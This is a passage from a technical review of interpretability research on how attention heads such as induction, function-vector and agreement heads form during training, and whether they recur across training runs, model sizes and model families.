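The full models that Singh and colleagues trained had eight heads in the second layer, and all of them showed some induction behavior. Removing the strongest, head 3, lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, to 98 percent, so the other seven together could compensate for nearly all of its loss. Removing any other single head made almost no difference. When the researchers kept only head 3 and removed the other seven, accuracy was also about 98 percent.

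Since these heads are all in the same layer, they are duplicates rather than backups, and their contributions add up. The first layer also had three duplicate previous-token heads, each of which supplied information to several induction heads. The models had no dropout, so redundancy, like self-repair, can develop without it.

Singh and colleagues repeated the training eight times from the same starting weights, each time with a different second-layer head active and the others switched off throughout. Each head learned the task nearly perfectly on its own, but later than the full network did. The extra heads therefore seem to speed up learning, even though the finished model hardly needs them.

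Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone and emerged first in the full network, as expected if the order depends on how quickly each head can lower the loss. However, this does not explain the rest of the order. Head 1 was among the slower learners when trained alone but emerged second in the full network, perhaps because head 3's progress helped it.

Unlike the surplus heads in the previous section's linear-attention models, the slower heads did not stay near zero, perhaps because the loss function is different. In a classification task, raising the correct label's score lowers the loss slightly even when the model already ranks that label first, so a second copying head can still reduce the loss.

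### Predicting when induction heads form

The number of tokens a model needs before induction heads form varies widely. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that it depends mainly on how the training text is divided into updates. They trained GPT-2-style models with different batch sizes (the number of texts per update) and context lengths (the number of tokens per text), and fitted this equation to the results:

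$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Here $U$ is the number of updates before the induction score begins to rise, $B$ is the batch size and $C$ is the context length. The number of tokens is $N = UBC$, so

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, the equation predicts that induction heads will appear after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces this to about 2,160 updates but raises the number of tokens to 71 million. With larger batches or longer contexts, induction heads therefore appear after fewer updates but more tokens.

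Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The token counts predicted by the equation had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed counts, and repeating six of the configurations with two more seeds gave similar results. The equation has no term for the learning rate or the kind of text, so it may not hold for a very different training setup.

Models whose induction heads emerge earlier do not always reach a lower final loss. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, increasing the batch size up to 64 made induction heads emerge earlier and lowered the final loss. Beyond 64, the final loss rose again, because every model trained on the same billion tokens and larger batches meant fewer updates.

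The effect of context length seems to conflict with Muşat and colleagues' theory that the time to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length. In their task, a longer context only adds wrong items for the model to rule out. In natural text, it also adds repeated phrases, and each update covers more tokens. Aoyama and colleagues think these two benefits outweigh the difficulty of ruling out more wrong items.

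### How much repetition is enough

Copying from earlier text helps predict natural text because phrases recur, but a repeated token may be followed by something different. Aoyama and colleagues therefore varied two properties of the training text separately. Frequency is the share of positions where the current token has appeared before. Reliability is how often the same continuation follows again. For example, if "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier and follows it again half the time "Mrs" recurs, the reliability is 0.5.

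They generated text from the word-pair statistics of English, imposed 60 combinations of the two properties and trained a small model on each. Induction heads formed only above a boundary, roughly

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

The boundary is at a reliability of about 0.20 when the frequency is 0.5, and rises to about 0.37 when the frequency is 0.1. Reliability matters more than the total amount of repetition. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces repeated pairs at 9 percent of positions, as does a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but induction heads formed only in the first case. In the second, copying the earlier continuation would usually be wrong.

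When each token in an artificial language was independent of the one before it, no head acquired the standard induction pattern, even at a repetition frequency and reliability of 0.9. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only in a language that had word categories and, like natural languages, a few very common words and many rare ones.

Another way to study the role of data is to trace a head back to individual training samples. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each sample contributed to an induction head with

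$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta L(z)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta f$$

where $\theta$ stands for the head's weights, $L(z)$ is the loss on sample $z$, $H$ describes the curvature of the loss and $f$ measures how well the head does induction. Giving sample $z$ more weight in training shifts the head's weights by an amount proportional to $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z)$. The last factor converts that shift into a change in $f$.

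The most influential samples were highly repetitive and included XML, code, LaTeX, database records and strings of meaningless repeated characters. Chen and colleagues then retrained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential samples, which made up at most 10 percent of the data in the relevant stretch of training, delayed the induction heads. Duplicating those samples made the heads appear earlier. Doing the same with random samples had little effect.

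Chen and colleagues found no abrupt trigger in the training data, even though the transition itself is abrupt. Influential samples were spread evenly over training, and samples from well before or well after the transition were also effective when the researchers inserted them during it. Induction scores still rose noticeably when the researchers ignored a random 95 percent of the samples in this period. They conclude that the evidence for copying accumulates steadily until the heads form. The rise with so few samples fits with the repetition threshold, because dropping samples at random leaves the frequency and reliability of repetition in the remaining text about the same.

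The data also help explain why induction heads appear in groups. Samples that Chen and colleagues selected for one induction head in the smallest model had about ten times as much influence on the other induction heads as on heads of other kinds. Text in which copying helps prediction trains several heads toward the same behavior at once.

### Watching heads differentiate

An induction score can show when a head becomes an induction head, but not what the head did before or how it differs from other induction heads. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure of how precisely training has had to set a head's weights, which can be used without first guessing what the head does.

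Let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby settings of the head's weights that raise the loss by less than $t$, with the rest of the model held fixed. The coefficient is

$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

Suppose a head has one weight $w$, and moving it away from its trained value of 0 raises the loss by $w^2$. The values of $w$ that raise the loss by less than $t$ span a width of $2\sqrt{t}$. This width is proportional to $t^{0.5}$, and the coefficient $\lambda$ is the exponent, 0.5. If the loss rises by $w^4$ instead, it is flatter near 0 and $\lambda$ is 0.25. A higher $\lambda$ means that it takes more information to specify weights that work equally well.

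Nobody can compute this volume directly for a real head, so Wang and colleagues sampled nearby weights with noisy training steps and measured how much the loss rose on average. To see which data a head had adapted to, they repeated the measurement using the loss on only one kind of text, such as code.

In a two-layer model without MLPs, all the heads' coefficients followed similar curves at first and then diverged. A standard clustering method, given only the curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions. Heads that followed simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets, ended up with low coefficients, while those that had memorized many common token combinations had high ones.

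Two induction heads in the second layer had nearly the same coefficient at the end of training, so they looked like duplicates. On code, however, one had a much higher coefficient than the other. Ablation supported this difference. Removing the head with the higher coefficient hurt performance most on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, while the cases that depended most on the other head were less structural. The two heads follow the same rule but partly specialize in different kinds of text.

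Several heads also changed function, helping to predict simple token combinations earlier in training and ending up as previous-token or induction heads. In this model, previous-token heads formed before induction heads, whereas in the minimal model of Muşat and colleagues, attention to the preceding item started growing last. In natural text, knowing the previous token has uses besides induction, such as recognizing a word that the tokenizer has split, so previous-token heads can form before induction heads.

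The coefficients are uncertain because the estimate assumes that training has reached a low point of the loss, which is rarely true partway through. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of heads more than their exact values. They studied very small models, so it is not yet known how well the curves would sort the heads of a large one.

### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Heads can keep changing long after the induction transition. A function-vector head writes a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

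To find function-vector heads, researchers first recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer, so an increase from 0.05 to 0.15 gives a score of 0.10.

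The top 2 percent of heads on the function-vector score hardly overlapped with the top 2 percent on the induction score, and seven of the 12 models had no overlap at all. But function-vector heads still tended to rank around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction, so an experiment that removes many induction heads will also remove some function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads and function-vector heads separately, each time sparing the strongest heads of the other kind. On tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt, removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Olsson and colleagues had used a different measure, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In most of the larger models, removing induction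 heads affected this gap more than removing function-vector heads did. The two measures therefore capture different abilities, although both are called in-context learning.

In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Aoyama and colleagues' equation puts the start of the rise at about 390 updates for Pythia's batch size and context length. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until training ended. Many had first been induction heads, with induction scores as high as those of the heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads become induction heads.

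They suggest two explanations for the drop in induction score. Induction may help a head learn something more useful, after which the head stops doing induction. Or the head may keep doing induction and add a second job, so that its attention spreads over more kinds of tokens and its induction score drops. They favor the first explanation because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot. However, that explanation doesn't account for function-vector heads that never did induction. A lower score on repeated random tokens also doesn't show that a head has stopped copying in ordinary text, where one head can have several jobs.

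### Training a model not to copy

If models need induction heads to develop later abilities, preventing the heads from forming should also prevent those abilities. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. When a pair of tokens repeated in a text, they excluded the second token of the repeated pair from the training loss. For example, if "Mr Dursley" has already appeared, predicting "Dursley" after a later "Mr" doesn't affect the loss. This rule excluded 31.7 percent of the tokens.

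They trained two billion-parameter models for 19,900 steps each, one this way and one normally. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads suddenly reached an induction score above 80 percent, while in the modified model only one head did, and it developed gradually. At step 5,000, the normal model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7 percent of the time, and the modified model 13.3 percent. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens ignored but chosen at random, could do so 93.5 percent of the time, so training on fewer tokens does not explain the difference.

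The modified model still learned tasks whose answers it could not simply copy, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other examples. It averaged 19.5 percent accuracy over 34 such tasks, compared with 20.6 percent for the normal model. Some tasks included cases where the right answer was also the answer to one of the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed those cases, the modified model scored 22.1 percent and the normal one 15.1 percent. The two models acquired these abilities at similar points in training. Function-vector heads also formed in the modified model, and its performance on the tasks depended on them.

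These abilities therefore do not require a sudden transition or a large group of strong induction heads. This weakens the stepping-stone explanation but does not rule it out, because one strong head remained and others kept a weaker form of the attention pattern. Most of the results come from a single run of each kind, although two more seeds and a pair of larger models showed similar trends.

In the same experiment, the normal model's use of context did not improve suddenly on tokens that copying cannot predict. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed during the induction transition therefore seems to come mostly from copying, which makes sense if nearly a third of tokens repeat an earlier pair. Chen and colleagues had found that data that strengthened induction heads also improved in-context learning, but they used a similar loss-based measure, so their result provides little evidence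 about tasks that require a new answer.

A further test suggests that some heads kept the induction pattern because small differences in their starting weights made them better candidates than others. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into the same model with its original random weights. The highest induction score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the top three heads in this test were also among the strongest at the end of normal training.

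### An agreement circuit that changes hands

A head's job can also pass to another head while the model's behavior stays almost the same. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed how Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M with different random seeds choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". The model has to carry the number of the subject, "keys", past the distracting word "cabinet".

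All 11 models learned the rule early. A model got credit only if it chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural version of a sentence. At step 512, every model's accuracy was below 2 percent. By step 2,000, less than 2 percent of the way through training, the median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9 percent. By the end, it had fallen to 91.7 percent.

To find the heads responsible, Yao and colleagues measured the gap between the log probabilities of the correct and incorrect verbs. In the final Pythia-1B, the gap averages 3.48. Replacing the output of head 7 in layer 13 (L13 H7) with its average reduces the gap to 1.15, a 67 percent drop, so the head is 67 percent necessary. Replacing it with the head's output from the sentence with the opposite subject number changes the gap to −1.25. The head is 68 percent sufficient because this change is 68 percent of the way to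 a full reversal, −3.48.

The table gives the lower of the two percentages for the three main heads during training.

| Step | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5 | 48.4 | under 2 |
| 2,000 | 49.4 | 30.7 | under 4 |
| 5,000 | 51.2 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| 8,000 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 |

Someone studying the model at step 2,000 would identify L15 H7 as the main agreement head and find almost nothing in L13 H7. At the end of training, they would find the roles reversed. Accuracy was 99.0 percent at step 2,000 and 94.8 percent at the end, so the switch is hard to detect from the model's behavior.

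The MLP neurons that supply the information changed less than the heads did. At step 2,000, it took about 555 neurons at the subject's position to account for half of the agreement behavior, and at the end of training it took about 31. Most of the neurons that mattered at step 18,000 still mattered at the end, but by then they sent their information mainly through L13 H7 instead of L15 H7.

None of the 11 models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and step 143,000. The leading head is a better guide to change than the full top three, because the third head often contributes little (6.4 percent in the final Pythia-1B). The leading head stayed the same in four of the ten smaller models and changed in six. The new leader was in an earlier layer in three of those six, a later layer in two and the same layer in one. Yao and colleagues do not know what causes these changes.

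Two of the six models whose leading head changed also had sudden jumps in training loss, which may have disrupted their circuits. In one, the jump came at around step 83,000 and did not harm agreement, yet none of the 12 most important subject neurons from step 50,000 were among the 30 most important at the end. The other model's jump came at around step 123,000 and removed much of its ability to choose the right verb. It relearned the rule in the remaining 20,000 steps, using about 255 subject neurons where 35 had been enough before.

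## Do the same specialized heads appear in other training runs, sizes and model families?

Most descriptions of specialized heads come from a single trained model. Researchers know the name mover heads of GPT-2 small in detail, but a second training run could have produced different heads. The heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, so they can't be matched across runs by their index. Comparing runs therefore requires another definition of what makes two heads the same.

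### Five senses of "the same head"

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which a head in one model can correspond to a head in another:

| Sense | What the two heads have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What they do | Both copy names |
| Timing | When in training they appear | Both appear after about 2 billion tokens |
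| Position | Their layer, or their relative depth | Both are halfway up the model |
| Relations | How they interact with other components | Both read from an earlier previous-token head |
| Weight space | Where their weights lie, or what shape they form | Both occupy the same region |

Two heads can match in one sense and differ in another. Trott treats a shared function as the minimum for calling two heads alike, and the other four senses as further evidence. Induction heads do well by this standard because they appear in models of many sizes, form at similar points in training, depend on previous-token heads and tend to sit at similar relative depths. Similarity in weight space is the hardest to test, because heads that behave identically can have very different weights.

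### Same timing, different layers

Comparing training runs requires training the same model many times, which is expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine new training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Including the originals, there are 50 runs, each with about 300 billion training tokens and 154 saved checkpoints. Each new seed changes both the starting weights and how documents are packed into batches, so these runs cannot separate the effects of the two.

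Runs of the same size reach similar accuracy, except for two 410-million-parameter runs whose training loss spiked. But even runs with similar accuracy often give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found about 0.5 at the end of training. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, this means they choose the same option 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Since the runs behave this differently, we should expect some differences between their heads.

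Trott compared previous-token heads across models of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with nine seeds at each size. Each head's score is the average weight it puts on the preceding token, over every token except the first. Trott tracked the highest score in each model over 16 checkpoints, using sentences from ten English stories.

At every model size, the highest score rose sharply between about step 512 and step 2,000, or after roughly 1 to 4 billion tokens. Curves from two seeds of the same size correlated at 0.99 on average, and curves from two models of different sizes correlated at 0.95. In larger models, the rise started slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

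These correlations are high partly because all the curves start flat and then rise once. The larger models may have higher peaks partly because they have more heads. The smallest model has 24 heads and the largest has 384, and the best of 384 scores will tend to be higher than the best of 24 even if the typical head scores the same.

The shared timing may not extend to other model families either. All the Pythia models have the same batch size and context length. Aoyama and colleagues' equation for when induction heads form depends on these, not on model size. If previous-token heads behave similarly, a family trained with a different batch size could develop the same heads on a different schedule.

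The heads' position in the model was less consistent across runs than the timing of their appearance. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest previous-token heads appeared in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. A second score, comparing attention to the previous token with attention to the current one, gave the same results for timing but not for position. Trott measured only attention, so these are candidate previous-token heads whose function is untested.

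In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found a similar pattern for heads that help determine a word's meaning. The word "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", so they looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the word before it. In all nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model, this attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

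The two experiments may have found some of the same heads. Rivière and Trott identified two candidates in layer 3 of the original 14-million-parameter model and tested them on phrases like "friendly sort of lamb". One still attended to "friendly", but the other attended to "of", as a previous-token head would. In the nine-seed check, the informative word always came immediately before the noun, so a plain previous-token head could have been the strongest in any of those runs. Ablation confirmed that the two heads matter in the original model, but the researchers did not repeat it in the other seeds.

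### Matching heads across 50 retrainings

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all the heads in a model instead of looking for a particular type. They trained 24 versions of a GPT-style model 50 times each, from different seeds. The versions covered every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLPs or no MLPs, and two optimizers. The team also trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, five times with each optimizer.

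To score a head, they took one run as the "anchor" and looked for the most similar head in the same layer of every other run. With $N$ runs and a set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$, the stability of head $i$ in anchor run $m$ is

$$\bar{s}_{ij}^{(m,n)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \cos\!\big(A_i^m(p),\, A_j^n(p)\big), \qquad S_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\, \max_j\, \bar{s}_{ij}^{(m,n)}$$

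where $A_i^m(p)$ is the head's attention pattern on prompt $p$, written out as one long list of numbers. The cosine is 1 if two patterns are proportional and 0 if they never put weight in the same place. Taking the best match means that head numbers don't matter.

Suppose the prompt has three tokens and the anchor head always attends to the previous token. The first token can attend only to itself, so the rows of the pattern are (1), (1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). In a second run, one candidate head has rows (1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and its cosine similarity with the anchor head is 0.98. Another candidate always attends to the first token, with rows (1), (1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and its cosine similarity is 0.67. The anchor head's score against this run is the higher of the two, 0.98. If its best match in a third run scores 0.70, its stability is the mean of 0.98 and 0.70, which is 0.84.

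In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and MLPs, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again toward the last layer. This dip was deepest in the 8- and 12-layer models, where the least stable layer was between 40 and 80 percent of the way through the network. Allowing a head to match heads in any layer of the other run raised the scores slightly but did not change the overall pattern. Most heads matched best within their own layer, although heads in the middle layers often matched better with a neighboring layer.

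Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and it tended to be lower in layers with larger query weights. Bali and colleagues report that this second correlation was negative in all 18 versions with more than two layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. The other eight versions have only two layers, and a correlation computed from two points is always 1 or −1.

This link led the researchers to compare two optimizers, Adam and AdamW. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step (by 0.001 percent here), so weights stay large only if the training data keep increasing them. AdamW clearly increased stability in the deeper models and in all those without MLPs, with little change in perplexity. The comparison isolates the effect of weight decay in models with up to 8 layers, but the GPT-2 small runs with AdamW also used twice the learning rate of those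 with Adam, so weight decay may not explain the whole difference there.

If changing weight decay alone can affect how similar heads are across training runs, then whether a head recurs depends partly on the training recipe. Bali and colleagues did not test Muon, an optimizer that made all the heads in a simple model learn at the same time.

### What inflates the matching score

The score compares where heads attend and not what they write, so attention sinks can make unrelated heads look alike. Suppose two heads each put a share $w$ of their attention on the first token and the rest on a single other token, a different one for each head. For that row of the pattern, the cosine is

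$$\frac{w^2}{w^2 + (1-w)^2}$$

The heads score 0.99 when 90 percent of their attention is on the sink, even though the rest goes to entirely different words. They score 0.69 when the sink gets 60 percent, so a layer average of 0.70 could come from heads that share only a moderate sink.

Nobody has measured how much attention sinks affect the results. By default, the models in this experiment add a start marker to each prompt, and such markers often serve as sinks. Xu classifies 43 to 78 percent of the heads in models with around a billion parameters as sink heads, but the share may be lower in much smaller models. Sinks probably don't explain the dip in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B they are slightly more common from the third layer on, so they would raise the middle layers' scores at least as much as the first layer's. Removing the first token's column from every attention pattern and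 recomputing the scores would be a simple check.

The high scores may also reflect similarity among heads within a layer. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble the other heads in their own layer, while heads in the middle layers are more distinct. If all eight heads in a layer spread their attention evenly, each will have a near-perfect match in any run. A stability of 1.0 would then mean only that the layer has no distinctive heads. Comparing each head's match in another run with its closest match in its own layer would help distinguish specialized heads that recur from heads that match because the whole layer is alike.

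Several anchor heads can also match the same head in another run. If the anchor has two previous-token heads and the other run has one, both anchor heads match it and count as stable. A head in the other run that matches nothing in the anchor does not affect the score.

Some of the effect of prompt length is arithmetic. If one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the current one, their patterns agree only in the first row, where the first token can attend only to itself. The cosine similarity between the patterns is therefore $1/n$ for a prompt of $n$ tokens. It falls from 0.20 at 5 tokens to 0.02 at 50, even though neither head's behavior changes.

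The middle-layer dip is still good evidence that attention patterns vary between runs, since most of these problems make heads look more alike than they are. How much they would vary in a typical language model is less clear. The small models were trained on 2 billion tokens in batches of 5 texts, while Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of 1,024. Smaller batches make updates noisier, which might push runs further apart.

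### Are the unstable heads important?

In later layers, the heads that were less stable across training runs tended to be the more important ones. Bali and colleagues found this by zeroing each head in the anchor run and comparing the rise in perplexity with the head's stability. The variation between runs therefore matters more than it would if it were confined to heads that do little.

The trend is weak. The correlations within each layer were small and noisy, as expected with so few heads. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation must be above about 0.71 or below about -0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Zero ablation also distorts the measurements, and self-repair can hide a head's importance. The result gives no reason to assume that the important heads are the ones that recur, but it does not establish that they are harder to reproduce.

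Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was much more stable than the heads. They measured its stability with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when pairs of inputs that have similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other. CKA ignores rotations, so two runs can score highly even if they store the same information in different directions. The cosine between attention patterns does not ignore rotations. The two scores are therefore on different scales, and a higher score for the residual stream does not by itself show that it varies less.

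van der Wal and colleagues provide separate evidence that what the stream contains is fairly consistent. They trained simple classifiers to read seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and named entities, from the models' internal vectors. The classifiers' accuracy followed similar paths in different seeds. This fits the view that the single head is the wrong unit, since runs could arrive at similar information through different divisions of labor.

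### Ten runs that need different numbers of heads

In *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues compared what heads do in different runs on the task of choosing the right name. They took pairs of prompts that differ in which name is repeated, and therefore in the correct answer. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last token of one prompt with those from the other prompt. If the model then preferred the other prompt's answer, those heads carried the information that determines the choice. They counted a set as sufficient if the replacement produced this switch for more than 90 percent of the pairs.

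All ten runs of Pythia-160M were 91 to 99 percent accurate on the task, but the smallest sufficient set differed:

| Heads needed | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 (smallest set found) | 1 |

The researchers checked every possible set of one or two heads among the model's 144, so these counts do not depend on a partial search.

The 90 percent cutoff for calling a single head sufficient does not explain all the differences between runs. It can exaggerate small ones, because a head that succeeds 91 percent of the time passes and one that succeeds 89 percent of the time fails. But the best single head worked on 99.4 percent of prompts in one run and only 23.6 percent in another. Someone who studied only the first run could reasonably conclude that one specialized head performs the task, while the second run would suggest that several heads share it.

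Results sometimes vary less between seeds. In each of five models that had GPT-2 small's architecture and differed only in their seed, exactly one pair of heads was sufficient. The original GPT-2 small needed three.

The number of heads needed also changed during training. In one Pythia run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 percent from step 20,000 onward, but the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93 percent to 29 percent, and the smallest sufficient set of heads grew from one to five. Some of the variation between finished models may therefore come from stopping training at different points in this process. Consistent with this, Yao and colleagues found that the leading agreement head often changed after the model had learned the rule.

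The experiment identifies which heads are enough to change the answer at the last token, but not which heads supply their inputs. It also doesn't establish whether the heads in different runs work the same way.

### The same steps with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) asked whether the method a model uses to perform a task persists. They searched for the circuits behind four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, throughout training. The tasks were choosing the right name, choosing a pronoun, giving an end year later than a start year, and matching a verb to its subject.

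Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, and successor heads appeared at about the same time. Successor heads attend to an item in a sequence, such as Thursday, and predict the next one, Friday. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

Individual heads did not always keep the same function. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one after 30 billion. The main successor head, head 9 of layer 5, lost its successor behavior toward the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 acquired more of it. Performance on the tasks remained stable.

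Tigges and colleagues checked whether the algorithm for the names task had changed along with the heads. They tested the three steps known from GPT-2 small: detecting the repeated name, steering the name-mover heads away from it, and writing the answer. In Pythia, name-mover and copy-suppression heads both carry out the last step.

They scored each step by dividing the effect of disrupting its heads by the effect of disrupting every component that could do the same job. For example, suppose disrupting everything that feeds the name movers lowers the correct name's margin by 2.0, and disrupting only the heads that steer them away from the repeated name lowers it by 1.4. The steering step then scores 70 percent.

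In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for name movers and copy-suppression heads. The scores stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed. The models therefore seem to keep the same broad method while the heads that carry it out change.

The evidence is stronger for the last step than for the others. In those other steps, up to half of the effect could come from components outside the proposed algorithm. The researchers also selected heads at each checkpoint partly for behaving like the expected types. The procedure can confirm that a known algorithm is still present, but it would not identify a new one operating alongside it.

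The larger models' circuits included heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token, but Pythia-160M's circuit did not. Larger models also tended to have more components in their circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task, though these come from only a few model sizes in one family.

A head type can also become more general with size. Rivière and Trott tested their meaning-related heads in both Pythia-410M and the 14-million-parameter model. In the smaller model, largely separate heads attended to the informative word depending on whether it was an adjective, a noun or a verb. In the larger model, some heads attended to it in all three cases, even when other words came in between.

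However, ablating the selected heads did about 30 times as much damage in the small model as in the larger one, where the effect was tiny and disappeared in the last layers. The larger model may have more heads that can do the same job, so finding a more general version of a head does not mean the model relies on it more.

### Larger models and other families

He and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence from larger models. They applied their test to seven instruction-tuned models from three families, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Three models from one family recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9 percent accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads for this, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models each needed exactly three. The number of heads that deliver an answer therefore does not simply grow with model size. But the test covered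 only one training run of each model, so the difference could come from the random seed as easily as from the size.

There is good evidence that head functions recur across model families. Retrieval heads, for example, appear in Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral models. But the same function can have different effects in different families. In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads hurt performance on the names task because they lower the score of the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that these heads help in Pythia, because both names are already strong predictions and the heads mainly suppress the repeated, incorrect one. Xu also found that models differ in which kind of attention pattern matters for this task.

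Specialized heads match poorly by position across models. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For each head, it measured an attention-based signal that tends to be low in certain heads when a model is making something up. Both models had heads with a strong signal, but the values at matching layer and head numbers correlated at only 0.04. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so a low correlation was likely even if both models had their strong-signal heads in the same layers.

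Bar-Shalom and colleagues built a detector that ignores the order of the heads within each layer. In tests covering 16 language models, it worked on models it had not been trained on and did better than a method that first tried to match heads across models. Useful attention patterns therefore seem to recur in different models even where a head-by-head match is hard to find. The detector also uses the probabilities a model gives its tokens, so attention does not account for all of its success.

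Heads that affect nearly every task are an exception to the rule about position. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* found these "universal" heads in all the Llama models it tested and in two Qwen models, usually among the last heads in the first or second layer. When the researchers removed one from Llama-3.1-8B, the model often repeated a single sentence while solving math problems, and it answered every request in one programming test with the same prime-checking function.

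The heads could appear in the same layer because models need a basic operation early on. Their shared position within the layer is more puzzling, because nothing in the architecture favors the last heads. Some of these models may share it because their weights came from the same earlier model, in which case they are not independent examples.

Architecture may also affect which layers specialized heads appear in. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studied a model with multi-head latent attention, in which all the heads in a layer compute their keys and values from the same compressed vector. All five of its induction heads were in layer 12, whereas researchers had found them spread over several layers in ordinary transformers. The paper suggests that the shared vector makes it efficient to have induction heads in the same layer. This hypothesis is based on one model, and the test used only attention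 patterns on short children's stories.

Any comparison between models must also allow for labeling errors. Makou and colleagues used attention patterns to assign roles to heads in five Pythia models. When they repeated this with a new sample of inputs, only 77 to 87 percent of heads in the same model kept their label. If two training runs agree on 80 percent of their heads, they may therefore differ no more than a single run does when it is labeled twice.

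### How far the evidence reaches

The closest comparisons between seeds cover small models. Bali and colleagues compared 50 runs of models with up to 8 layers, but only five runs per optimizer of their largest model, which has 124 million parameters. The largest Pythia model with ten seeds has 410 million. Evidence on names-task circuits covers models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and evidence on the number of heads that deliver an answer covers models with up to 7.6 billion, but both rely on one run per model. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as the largest ten-seed Pythia.

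A direct test would require about ten runs of a model with at least 7 billion parameters. According to van der Wal and colleagues, another group had trained ten Llama-2-7B models with different seeds, on 210 billion tokens each, but had not released them. With those models, researchers could do much of the test without new training. A few more runs that shared either starting weights or data order, but not both, could show which matters more.

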